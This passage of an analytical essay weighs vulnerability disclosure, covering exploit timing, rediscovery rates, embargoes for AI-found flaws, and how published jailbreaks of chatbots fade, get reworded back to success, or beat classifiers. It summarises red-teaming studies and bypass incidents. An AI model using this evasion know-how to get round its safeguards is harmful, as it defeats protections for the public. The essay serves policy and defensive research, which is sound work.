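Something like this probably explains part of the fall in Mandiant's figure. In its 2023 analysis, 97 of 138 exploited flaws (70 per cent) were zero-days, up from about 62 per cent in the previous two years. Help Net Security suggests that the share may have risen because investigators had become better at detecting zero-days. The dates of the attacks are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims and software makers often don't reveal when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

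A negative mean is weak evidence of how attackers respond to publication, because an attack that began before the patch can't have been a response to it. It is better evidence of how often attackers find valuable flaws first, which is a reason not to assume that keeping a flaw secret prevents its exploitation.

Zero-days appear less common in VulnCheck's data than in Mandiant's. VulnCheck found attacks on or before the publication date for 23 per cent of the 495 flaws, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Old flaws lower this percentage, but it was still only 33 per cent among flaws less than a year old. The rest of the gap is presumably because the two companies look at different attacks. Mandiant investigates serious break-ins, where intruders are more likely to use rare and expensive methods, while VulnCheck includes many mass attacks on ordinary websites.

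VulnCheck's median could have fallen from 120 to 80 days even if attackers reacted to new announcements no faster than before. Only 39 per cent of the flaws came under attack within a month of publication, so the median depends on when the others were attacked. Nearly a third were more than a year old, and 11 per cent were more than four years old. The median falls if attackers take up fewer very old flaws in one half-year, or have more recent ones to choose from.

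The series from Lbath and colleagues is the most relevant to the effect of publication, because it starts at publication and concentrates on the weeks that follow. It shows no trend. However, CISA may list a flaw well after the first attack, and the series leaves out flaws that CISA listed after more than 90 days. If attackers who used to wait six months now waited ten days, the flaws they exploited would enter the sample with times longer than the usual two to five days, and the median could rise even though attacks had sped up.

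Laboratory tests show that attackers could be faster. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for web browsers within hours of seeing the patches. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six versions of Firefox from information public when each version came out. Lbath and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why nothing similar appears in the records. Defenders may be handling the extra flaws successfully, or attackers may not yet be using such models on a large scale or in ways the records capture.

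### How many attackers join

Individual cases show roughly how many groups respond to a disclosure. In February 2026 BeyondTrust, which makes software for controlling computers remotely, disclosed a flaw that an AI agent had found. Greig reports that Google saw one group exploiting it within four days and five more within seven. Some groups stole data, and others installed cryptocurrency miners.

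In 2025, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch came out in July, and at least three more used it afterwards, according to Help Net Security. These are minimums because one company sees only some of the attackers. The case shows that disclosure can bring in new groups even when others have already found the flaw.

Releasing a working exploit doesn't always lead to attacks. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72 per cent had no known attacks, and Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the date of the first attack. Help Net Security reports that attackers quickly used a published exploit for a WordPress payments add-on, because it was simple and they could automate it. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's security devices, which had several layers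 of protection, even though exploits were public and the flaw had received immediate attention. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that published knowledge matters only to people who can use it.

### How quickly owners patch

A private report often doesn't lead to a patch. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws to outside software makers. Makers fixed 58 to 94 per cent of the flaws when researchers selected and checked each report carefully, but only 5 to 26 per cent when researchers sent reports in bulk. The programmes dealt with different software and some reports were newer than others, so the way of reporting may not fully explain the difference. Still, a 90-day deadline is of limited use when a small team of volunteers has hundreds of reports waiting.

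After the maker releases a patch, owners still have to install it. In large organisations, a patch for a program on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, half had the patch after 27 days when the software updated itself silently, compared with 41 days when users had to install it themselves. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited flaws in 2025. CISA's 2026 guidance calls for patching the most dangerous flaws within three days.

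These figures can replace some of the invented numbers in the attacker-day model. If owners patch half of the remaining computers every 27 days, each attacking group gets the equivalent of about 39 days (27/ln 2) of access to all of them. One group that had the flaw to itself for 312 days, the average that Bilge and Dumitras found, would get 312 days. Publishing the flaw together with a patch therefore reduces total attacker-days as long as no more than eight groups attack, or five if the half-life is 41 days.

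The six groups that Google saw attacking BeyondTrust's customers would be below the first limit and above the second. So the speed of patching could decide whether such a disclosure does more good than harm, although the real number of attackers was probably higher. The calculation also assumes that an attacker already had the flaw, which may not be true in this case because a defensive AI agent discovered it.

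Published flaws eventually become less useful to attackers. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, found that attackers have the most success in the first two years after disclosure. Their success declines because owners gradually patch their machines, which is not why an anomaly's return declines.

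## Whether someone else would have found it anyway

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until an attacker finds it independently. The person deciding whether to publish can seldom tell whether an attacker already knows of the flaw or will soon find it. Researchers can at least estimate how often someone else independently finds the same flaw, which is called *rediscovery*.

The question is especially pressing for governments. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in popular software can tell the maker, or it can keep the flaw for spying and leave its own citizens' computers unpatched. Those citizens may lose a great deal if a hostile agency finds the same flaw a month later, but little if nobody else finds it for ten years.

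### How long a secret lasts

Suppose independent finders come across a flaw at an average rate of r a month. In a very short time dt, the chance that one of them finds it is r · dt. Multiplying together the chances of getting through every such moment without a discovery gives the probability that the flaw is still secret after t months:

P(t) = exp(−rt)

The two rates in this table are illustrations rather than measurements.

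| Time since the first discovery | Still secret if r = 0.01 | Still secret if r = 0.135 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | over 99% | 97% |
| 30 days | 99% | 87% |
| 90 days | 97% | 67% |
| 1 year | 89% | 20% |

At the lower rate, a researcher who gives the maker 90 days will still be the only finder of about 97 per cent of flaws when the deadline arrives. At the higher rate, somebody else finds a third of the flaws before then, and the researcher would have to shorten the deadline to about a week to get back to 97 per cent.

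The rate depends on how many people are searching and how likely each is to find this flaw. If 100 people search a program and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the flaw in a month, r is 0.01. AI can raise both numbers by letting more people search and helping each of them examine more code.

In practice, the rate of rediscovery is rarely steady. People find easy flaws early, so a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is probably hard to find and has a better than average chance of staying secret for another year. Publishing a flaw in one part of a program also leads others to look there, and several people may find a neighbouring flaw within days.

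The formula also counts every finder, including those who report the flaw and harm nobody. If one finder in ten is an attacker, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days is about 4 per cent at the higher rate.

### Two measurements from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examined a private stock of 207 exploits. A group of professional flaw-hunters had built up the stock between 2002 and 2016, aiming at flaws that had no patch. More than half of these flaws had still not become public when Ablon and Bogart checked.

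A simple average of the lifetimes would be misleading because the longest ones had not ended yet. Ablon and Bogart therefore borrowed methods from medical research, which has the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They fitted the constant-rate formula to the 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status, and estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent range of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, somewhat faster than a constant rate would predict, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

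An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to r = 0.012 a month, close to the lower rate in the table. At that rate, about 13.5 per cent of the flaws would become public each year, but the study's headline annual figure is 5.76 per cent.

To get the lower figure, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks the stock once a year and throws out whatever has become public, and they took the median of the yearly losses. This stock included exploits that the other calculation left out, such as those whose flaw had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. For 90-day periods the median loss was 0.87 per cent, but in some of those periods no flaw became public, which pulls the median towards zero. The average life implies a loss of about 3.5 per cent over 90 days, which is a better guide for someone choosing a deadline.

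Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rediscovery rate can support secrecy for two reasons. Flaws may be so hard to find that nobody else will find this one. Or they may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case patching this flaw would protect customers only a little, because an attacker could soon find another. But even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much if the damage would be severe.

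In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined software makers' records of reported bugs. They looked mainly at serious flaws in four open-source products and counted how many at least two different parties had reported.

| Product | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone software) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
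| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a revised version, in which the team lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox after finding that some of the Chrome duplicates were repeat reports from one person or from Google's automatic testing system.

Most second reports came quickly. For Android, 13.9 per cent of flaws were reported again within a month of the first report and 20.2 per cent within three months. For Chrome, the figures were 6.9 and 9.5 per cent. Second reports slowed after the first month partly because finders have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded.

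For the same reason, the true rates are probably higher. An open-source project may patch a flaw within a week, which leaves little time for a second report. OpenSSL's records also credit only one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, although two groups found it within days of each other in 2014. However, people hoping for a reward sometimes submit the same bug under several names, which inflates the measured rates somewhat.

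Over three months, a second party reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws, while roughly 3.5 per cent of the flaws in the private stock became public. Much of the gap is probably due to who was looking and what they were looking for. Many people search Chrome and Android, often with similar automatic tools, and Google pays for what they find. The private group wanted flaws that its customers could use in operations, and about 60 per cent of its exploits were for software whose code is not public. The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted any case of two people reporting the same bug, whereas Ablon and Bogart counted only cases where someone outside the private group found a flaw the group already had.

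An intelligence agency's stockpile probably resembles the private one, while a researcher who has just found a browser bug should expect a higher chance that others will find it too. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and told nobody. That group includes most attackers, so both may understate the danger of keeping a flaw secret.

### What AI search has changed

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, asked on the public mailing list oss-security whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models.

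Other developers replied that they were receiving reports of the same flaws from more than one source. Clemens Lang had seen independent groups report the same flaw during its embargo (quoted in Greg KH, 2026). The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH) added that this was happening with Linux within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a program for sharing files with Windows computers, were reported more than once.

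Bagnall did not give the period over which those duplicates arrive. If it is 90 days, his estimate matches the higher rate in the first table, and if it is 30 days, r is about 0.4. He noticed that the invalid reports were all invalid in different ways, which suggests that separate searches are finding the same real flaws rather than repeating one tool's mistakes.

Some figures from before AI search were not much lower than a third. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues in 2017 that 28 per cent of bugs in its second most serious class had more than one finder, as did 17 per cent of those in its most serious class.

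Linux provides better evidence of a change because the same developers can compare their experience over time. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle Linux security reports, described the change in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in April. Two years earlier, the private list for reporting Linux flaws received two or three reports a week. By 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. It also received duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau said had "never happened before".

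Not every duplicate report, however, shows that a flaw would not have stayed secret. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security list almost entirely unmanageable* (2026) reproduces a message in which Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complains that people on the list spend their time telling bug reporters that a bug "was already fixed a week/month ago". The fix was already public when those reporters found the bug, so their reports are weak evidence of how long it would have stayed secret without one.

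*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) describes the fastest rediscovery in these accounts. After Copy Fail, a serious Linux flaw, was published at the end of April, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were insufficient and reported a related flaw. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same related flaw nine hours later. The chance of a second discovery within nine hours is about 1 in 8,000 at the lower rate in the table and 1 in 600 at the higher one. Among thousands of reports, a few such coincidences will occur, and people write about them. Chen may also have been following up Copy Fail, in which case the two searches had the same starting point.

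Sometimes many people find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that in April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand told an online shop about a flaw and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The flaw let anyone buy goods for free, so people may have been unusually tempted to look for it.

Flaws that AI finds can also stay secret for weeks. The security company Wiz used AI models to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and reported it on 24 August 2026. Wiz may not have been the only firm to find it, since PHP's developers eventually patched it along with other flaws, and the reports for that group came from more than one firm. But according to Willison, exploits began to circulate only after a leak on 20 October, eight weeks after Wiz's report.

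### When a hint gives the flaw away

The PHP leak consisted of the identifying numbers of two flaws, which appeared on forums and social media without technical details. PHP's developers brought the patch forward by a day, to the afternoon of 21 October. About five hours after the leak, Calif, another firm that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The video revealed a little more, and the PHP Foundation believes it helped others build exploits faster. Some exploits were circulating before the patch came out.

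A public fix can reveal far more than a rumour. Linux developers often fix a flaw quietly in their public code while discussing the danger in private. They did this with Kim's flaw, under an embargo until 12 May. On 7 May a researcher known as SiCk published an exploit. SiCk (2026) explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from reading the public fix, which another researcher had already compared to Copy Fail, and not from a leak by anyone inside the embargo. Kim then released the details early, before the full set of patches was ready, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

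AI makes it easier to watch for such fixes. Kaufman showed the Linux fix to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three classified it as one. When he showed them only the changed lines, without the description, one model rated it certain to be a security patch, one probable and one unlikely. Kaufman ran each test once and did not try any changes unrelated to security for comparison, so the models might also flag many of those.

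Attackers may already be watching for fixes. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described how his website started to receive probes for one type of flaw about ten minutes after a fix for such a flaw became public for discussion. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that his own AI agents had found a way to exploit the flaw from a rough description, well before the patch was public.

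Developers usually need much longer than ten minutes to turn a public fix into a version that people can install. According to a record from CIRCL (2026), a security centre in Luxembourg, a flaw in an OCaml web library was reported privately on 11 August that month. The fix became public on 14 August, and the fixed version was released on 20 August. Anyone who read the fix on the first day had six days to attack users who couldn't yet install it in the normal way.

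After React's developers released a set of security patches in 2026, Anand used a language model to build a working exploit from the code changes in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder, experienced specialists used to need days for this. But his exploit could only disable a server, which is often easier than taking control of it.

These are single cases, and people tend to report the surprising ones. Automatic scanners constantly try common attacks on websites, so some of the probes that Madhavapeddy saw might have come anyway. Neither his account nor Anand's experiment involved a successful break-in by a stranger. The broader records that Lbath and colleagues compiled showed no fall in the time from publication to known attacks. Still, the cases show that developers can no longer count on a quiet fix going unnoticed.

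### How long an embargo should last

Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that a developer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might make it easier for another user to find, because AI companies train their models on users' conversations. He did not know how long that would take and gave no example of it happening.

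Jacob Bachmeyer agreed that developers should treat these flaws as already public, because a model will give a similar answer to anyone who asks a similar question. That is true, but someone still has to ask about the code that contains the flaw. Automated searches of all the code make that more likely every month, though the PHP flaw suggests that finding a flaw can still take a while.

The Linux developers adopted much the same view. On 8 May, Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation* that anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at around the same time, often on the same day. The rule is now in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. Reporters must still not publish the input that triggers the bug and should only mention that they have one. Torvalds argued that a private list wastes everybody's time.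 Reporters can't see what others have sent to such a list, so openness should also reduce duplicates.

Bagnall countered that if AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, it matters more that everyone receives the patch at the same time. A flaw that three honest researchers know about is still unknown to most criminals, and publishing it would reveal it to all of them.

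The attacker-day model can show how much weight each side deserves. Suppose no attacker has the flaw when the maker receives the report, and attackers then find it at a rate of a per day. One who finds it on day s of an embargo lasting t days can use it for the remaining t − s days. Adding these up gives

expected attacker-days during the embargo = a · t²/2.

If attackers find the flaw at the higher rate in the first table, 0.0045 a day, a 90-day embargo allows about 18 attacker-days and a 7-day embargo about 0.1. Publishing without a patch could easily be worse, because six groups, the number Google saw attacking BeyondTrust's customers, would reach 18 attacker-days in three days.

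A high rate of rediscovery is therefore a strong argument for shorter embargoes and a weaker one for publishing before a patch exists. This conclusion would change if attackers found flaws much faster. If they found a flaw as quickly as people reported the one in Anand's online shop, a 90-day embargo would allow more than 900 attacker-days, but a 7-day embargo would still allow only about six.

Kaufman favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time. He argues that long embargoes make the repair seem less urgent than it is and limit who can help with it. AI can also speed up the repair, so an embargo of a few days may now be long enough to be useful.

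Many developers would struggle to meet such a deadline. PHP's developers took four weeks to acknowledge Wiz's report. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said on an online forum that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at. Getting an identifying number for a flaw, which used to take two or three days, took three or four weeks.

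The right length also depends on how users install patches. Bagnall notes that some of his colleagues seem to plan upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running large groups of servers, as a full-time job, while their own workstations update smaller programs automatically. Releasing a fix the day it is ready works well for the workstations, but the servers may stay vulnerable for weeks while attackers read the fix.

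## What happens to a jailbreak after it is published

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the model for every user at once, whereas server owners may take weeks to install a patch. A published jailbreak could therefore stay usable for much less time than a published software flaw, provided the company can fix the weakness and not just block the wording that people have posted.

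### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by rewriting the faulty lines of code. A language model's refusals can't be fixed this way because they come from training on examples of dangerous requests, which teaches the model an approximate boundary between what to refuse and what to answer. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a US think tank, argues that better examples make this boundary more accurate but that no model gets it right for every request.

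Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so companies also use *classifiers*, smaller AI models that screen requests and answers. Piet, Chow and colleagues note in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that a model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a company can update a classifier much more often.

Anthropic patched a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 within weeks, but the patch also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Three days after the model's release in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, because Amazon researchers had got round its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier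 that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

When a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, are free to download, the developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old copies. A business that runs such a model for customers can add a classifier, but an attacker with a private copy will leave it out. In the attacker-day model, the opening on that copy never closes. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that one published method drew unsafe answers from open models nearly 100 per cent of the time. The hosted models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the hardest to jailbreak.

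One jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues tested prompts written for ChatGPT on other models. The most effective ones succeeded 91 per cent of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97 per cent on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. But in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7 per cent) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models tested. Reliable prompts carried over more often between models built from the same base model. So someone who reports a jailbreak to only one company may leave others exposed, and usually can't know which ones without testing their models.

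### What happened to prompts from public forums

Shen and colleagues collected prompts people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. They combined a sample of these with questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules forbid, and counted how often the model gave a real answer. They ran the same test on three versions of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, from different dates.

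| Share of forbidden questions answered | 1 March 2023 | 13 June 2023 | 6 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked without a jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 55 prompts from the major families, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| 55 prompts from the major families, best | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 129 less common prompts, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| 129 less common prompts, best | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

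The first row is high because the forbidden subjects included legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often discussed anyway. The March version answered 5 per cent of questions about illegal activity when they were asked plainly and 52 per cent when they came with a jailbreak.

Jailbreak prompts from the major families worked almost as well on the June version of OpenAI's model as on the March version, but by November they had lost about 85 per cent of their success. The November version was more likely to answer a forbidden question asked plainly than one asked with a jailbreak prompt. It even refused to answer 1 + 1 when one of the old prompts accompanied it, while its answers to plain forbidden questions had hardly changed. OpenAI had apparently blocked the prompts without changing much about which subjects the model would discuss.

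It is harder to say whether publication caused this. A new version of a model may break old prompts by accident, and Shen and colleagues had no comparison group of private prompts. But an accident would not easily explain the refusal to add 1 and 1. OpenAI could have found the prompts on the forums or in its own records of conversations, where a widely copied text stands out. The success rate of the less common prompts fell by about 75 per cent, somewhat less than that of the others, and three still worked more than 80 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that popular jailbreaks stop working sooner, though the gap is modest and both groups had appeared online.

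Small changes in wording undid much of the repair. On the November version, they raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7 per cent to between 52 and 86 per cent, depending on the kind of change, and the average success rate from 10.3 per cent to between 27 and 39 per cent. Shen and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original prompt.

More recent evidence comes from smaller tests. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded 75 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The researchers disclosed it to developers. When they tried it on the later GPT-5.6 Sol, it was much less effective but still worked on some requests. OpenAI's filters blocked the longest prompts from two older attacks before they reached the model. Since the researchers compared two different models, the improvement may be due more to general progress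 in safeguards than to their disclosure.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one type of attack succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when they searched the replies for certain keywords, and 2.7 per cent of the time when an AI judge applied stricter instructions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, explain that jailbreaks often fill a reply with irrelevant material, which can mislead AI judges too. An apparent fall in success between a 2023 paper and a 2026 paper could therefore come entirely from a change in how success was measured. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing all three versions in the same way.

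A low success rate also doesn't mean that a jailbreak is dead. If a prompt gets through with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A prompt that works on average once in 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once if the user tries it 100 times. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies to each request in a set of unchanged requests, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer by the stricter measure. A company therefore has to notice and stop repeated attempts as well as lower the chance that any single attempt works.

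### Whether defences hold against new attacks

A developer can try to block everything that resembles a known jailbreak prompt, rather than blocking one prompt at a time. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six types of attack and three language models, each guarded by a classifier. They had another language model write up to 1,000 imitations of a single successful example of each type, then trained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests.

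The best version cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. For altered variants that the classifier had not seen, the factor was more than 15. Without the imitations, attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average across both groups, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

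This is good evidence that a developer can generalise from one report. But Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, while real attackers may study a defence and design an attack to defeat it. The experiment also assumes that the developer sees a successful attack before it does serious damage, which may not hold if one answer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. A detector retrained weekly on its own classifications missed only 0.3 per cent over the period, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests.

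Even the outdated detector caught more than nine jailbreaks in ten, so most of the later ones must have resembled the earlier ones. But the data probably exaggerate the similarity. Piet and colleagues drew many of the jailbreaks from a sharing website in proportion to users' votes, which favours jailbreaks that have long been popular. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

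Defences have done worse against experts with new methods. CNAS reports that Anthropic tested a set of defences in January 2026 with over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks and found no *universal* jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The next month, the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a stronger way of searching for jailbreaks. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It also broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours, although Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for that model. These tests involved different models and unusually skilled attackers, so they don't show how often ordinary criminals succeed.

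Published jailbreak techniques can also work in new combinations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. This suggests that publication had not led developers to remove the underlying weaknesses.

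On a hosted model, a published prompt loses its effectiveness, sometimes after months and sometimes within weeks if the company treats it as urgent. A good defence can also block close variants. The underlying weakness lasts much longer, although finding a new way to exploit it now takes far more work on the best-defended models than it did in 2023. On downloaded weights, both the prompt and the weakness can last indefinitely.

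### Whether to publish

One argument for publishing is that developers need examples to build defences. Peng and colleagues' results support this, but a private report would give the developer the same example without giving it to attackers. The argument is stronger for rival companies, which may have the same weakness but never see the private report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) observe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that people who find flaws affecting many companies often tell only one.

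Publication also lets users check what companies say about safety. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch, which Anthropic denied. The severity of the Amazon finding was also disputed. US officials took it seriously enough to restrict the model, while Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Outsiders could not settle either question without seeing the evidence, but they might not need the prompt itself if an independent laboratory could test it and publish the result.

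Publication can also pressure a company that ignores private reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

The main argument for withholding jailbreaks is that copying one takes almost no skill. Attackers often have to adapt a software exploit to its target, and most published exploits in Mandiant's data led to no known attacks. Piet and colleagues explain that with a universal jailbreak, by contrast, a user only has to paste the text and add a question. A ready-made jailbreak therefore puts nearly everyone with a keyboard in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", where publication helps attackers most.

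The answers jailbroken models give are also becoming more useful to attackers. A jailbreak can make a model perform worse, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) finds that this loss shrinks as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 30 to 40 per cent of its normal performance on average when jailbroken, depending on the test. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0 to 25 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning.

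The case for withholding a working prompt is stronger than the case for publishing it, and it stays strong after the repair, which is not true of most software flaws. Readers can reword the prompt, try it on another company's model or use it on downloaded weights. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, while letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a set period. This would keep most of the benefit of publication, provided the affected companies receive the details privately. Open weights can't be repaired after release, but a general warning could still help a developer decide whether to release the next model.

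### Who accepts reports

Many companies have no good channel for reporting a jailbreak. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of those policies, 90 per cent covered attempts to copy a model, but only 27 per cent covered jailbreaks.

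The largest developers have expanded their *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists a reward of up to $25,000 from Anthropic for a universal jailbreak, but Google's programme excluded jailbreaks and DeepSeek had no programme. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty in March 2026 for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. In July it made its bounty for biological risks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, though that bounty remains private. Anthropic runs a continuing programme partly to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

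According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in both companies' bounties for chemical and biological risks must sign agreements not to disclose their findings. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed, and it isn't clear whether participants may warn another company with the same weakness. Unlike coordinated disclosure of software flaws, these agreements set no date after which the finder may publish. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes in August 2026.

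Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

Companies also decide for themselves how serious a report is. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining it, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated informational, however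 widely it has spread.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind warn one another privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

Outside testers also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because looking for a jailbreak usually breaks a company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed protecting good-faith testers from both legal action and account suspension. It found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, a research institute. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard promise of legal protection that AI companies can adopt. CyberScoop compares it to a US Justice Department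 policy, announced four years earlier, of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Unlike that policy, HackerOne's standard protects testers only if a company agrees to it.

In 2025, Longpre and academic colleagues proposed a wider system for outsiders' reports, in which coordinated disclosure would cover safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities, and people who find flaws would share infrastructure with companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The paper estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

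The group's answer is a single form with six required fields, which can produce a report for every affected company. It can also send the report to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. The university says the centre's staff will review these reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. When the system launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly.

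## What announcing an AI capability gives to others

A published jailbreak works on models people can already use, but when a laboratory announces a new capability, outsiders may have no model that can do the task. How much the announcement helps them depends mainly on what the laboratory shares, which can range from only the fact that the task is possible to the model itself.

### Four levels of disclosure

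Suppose a laboratory has built a model that finds serious flaws in software. The laboratory can disclose four things, which help imitators and defenders in different ways.

| What the laboratory discloses | What it saves an imitator | What it gives a defender |
|---|---|---|
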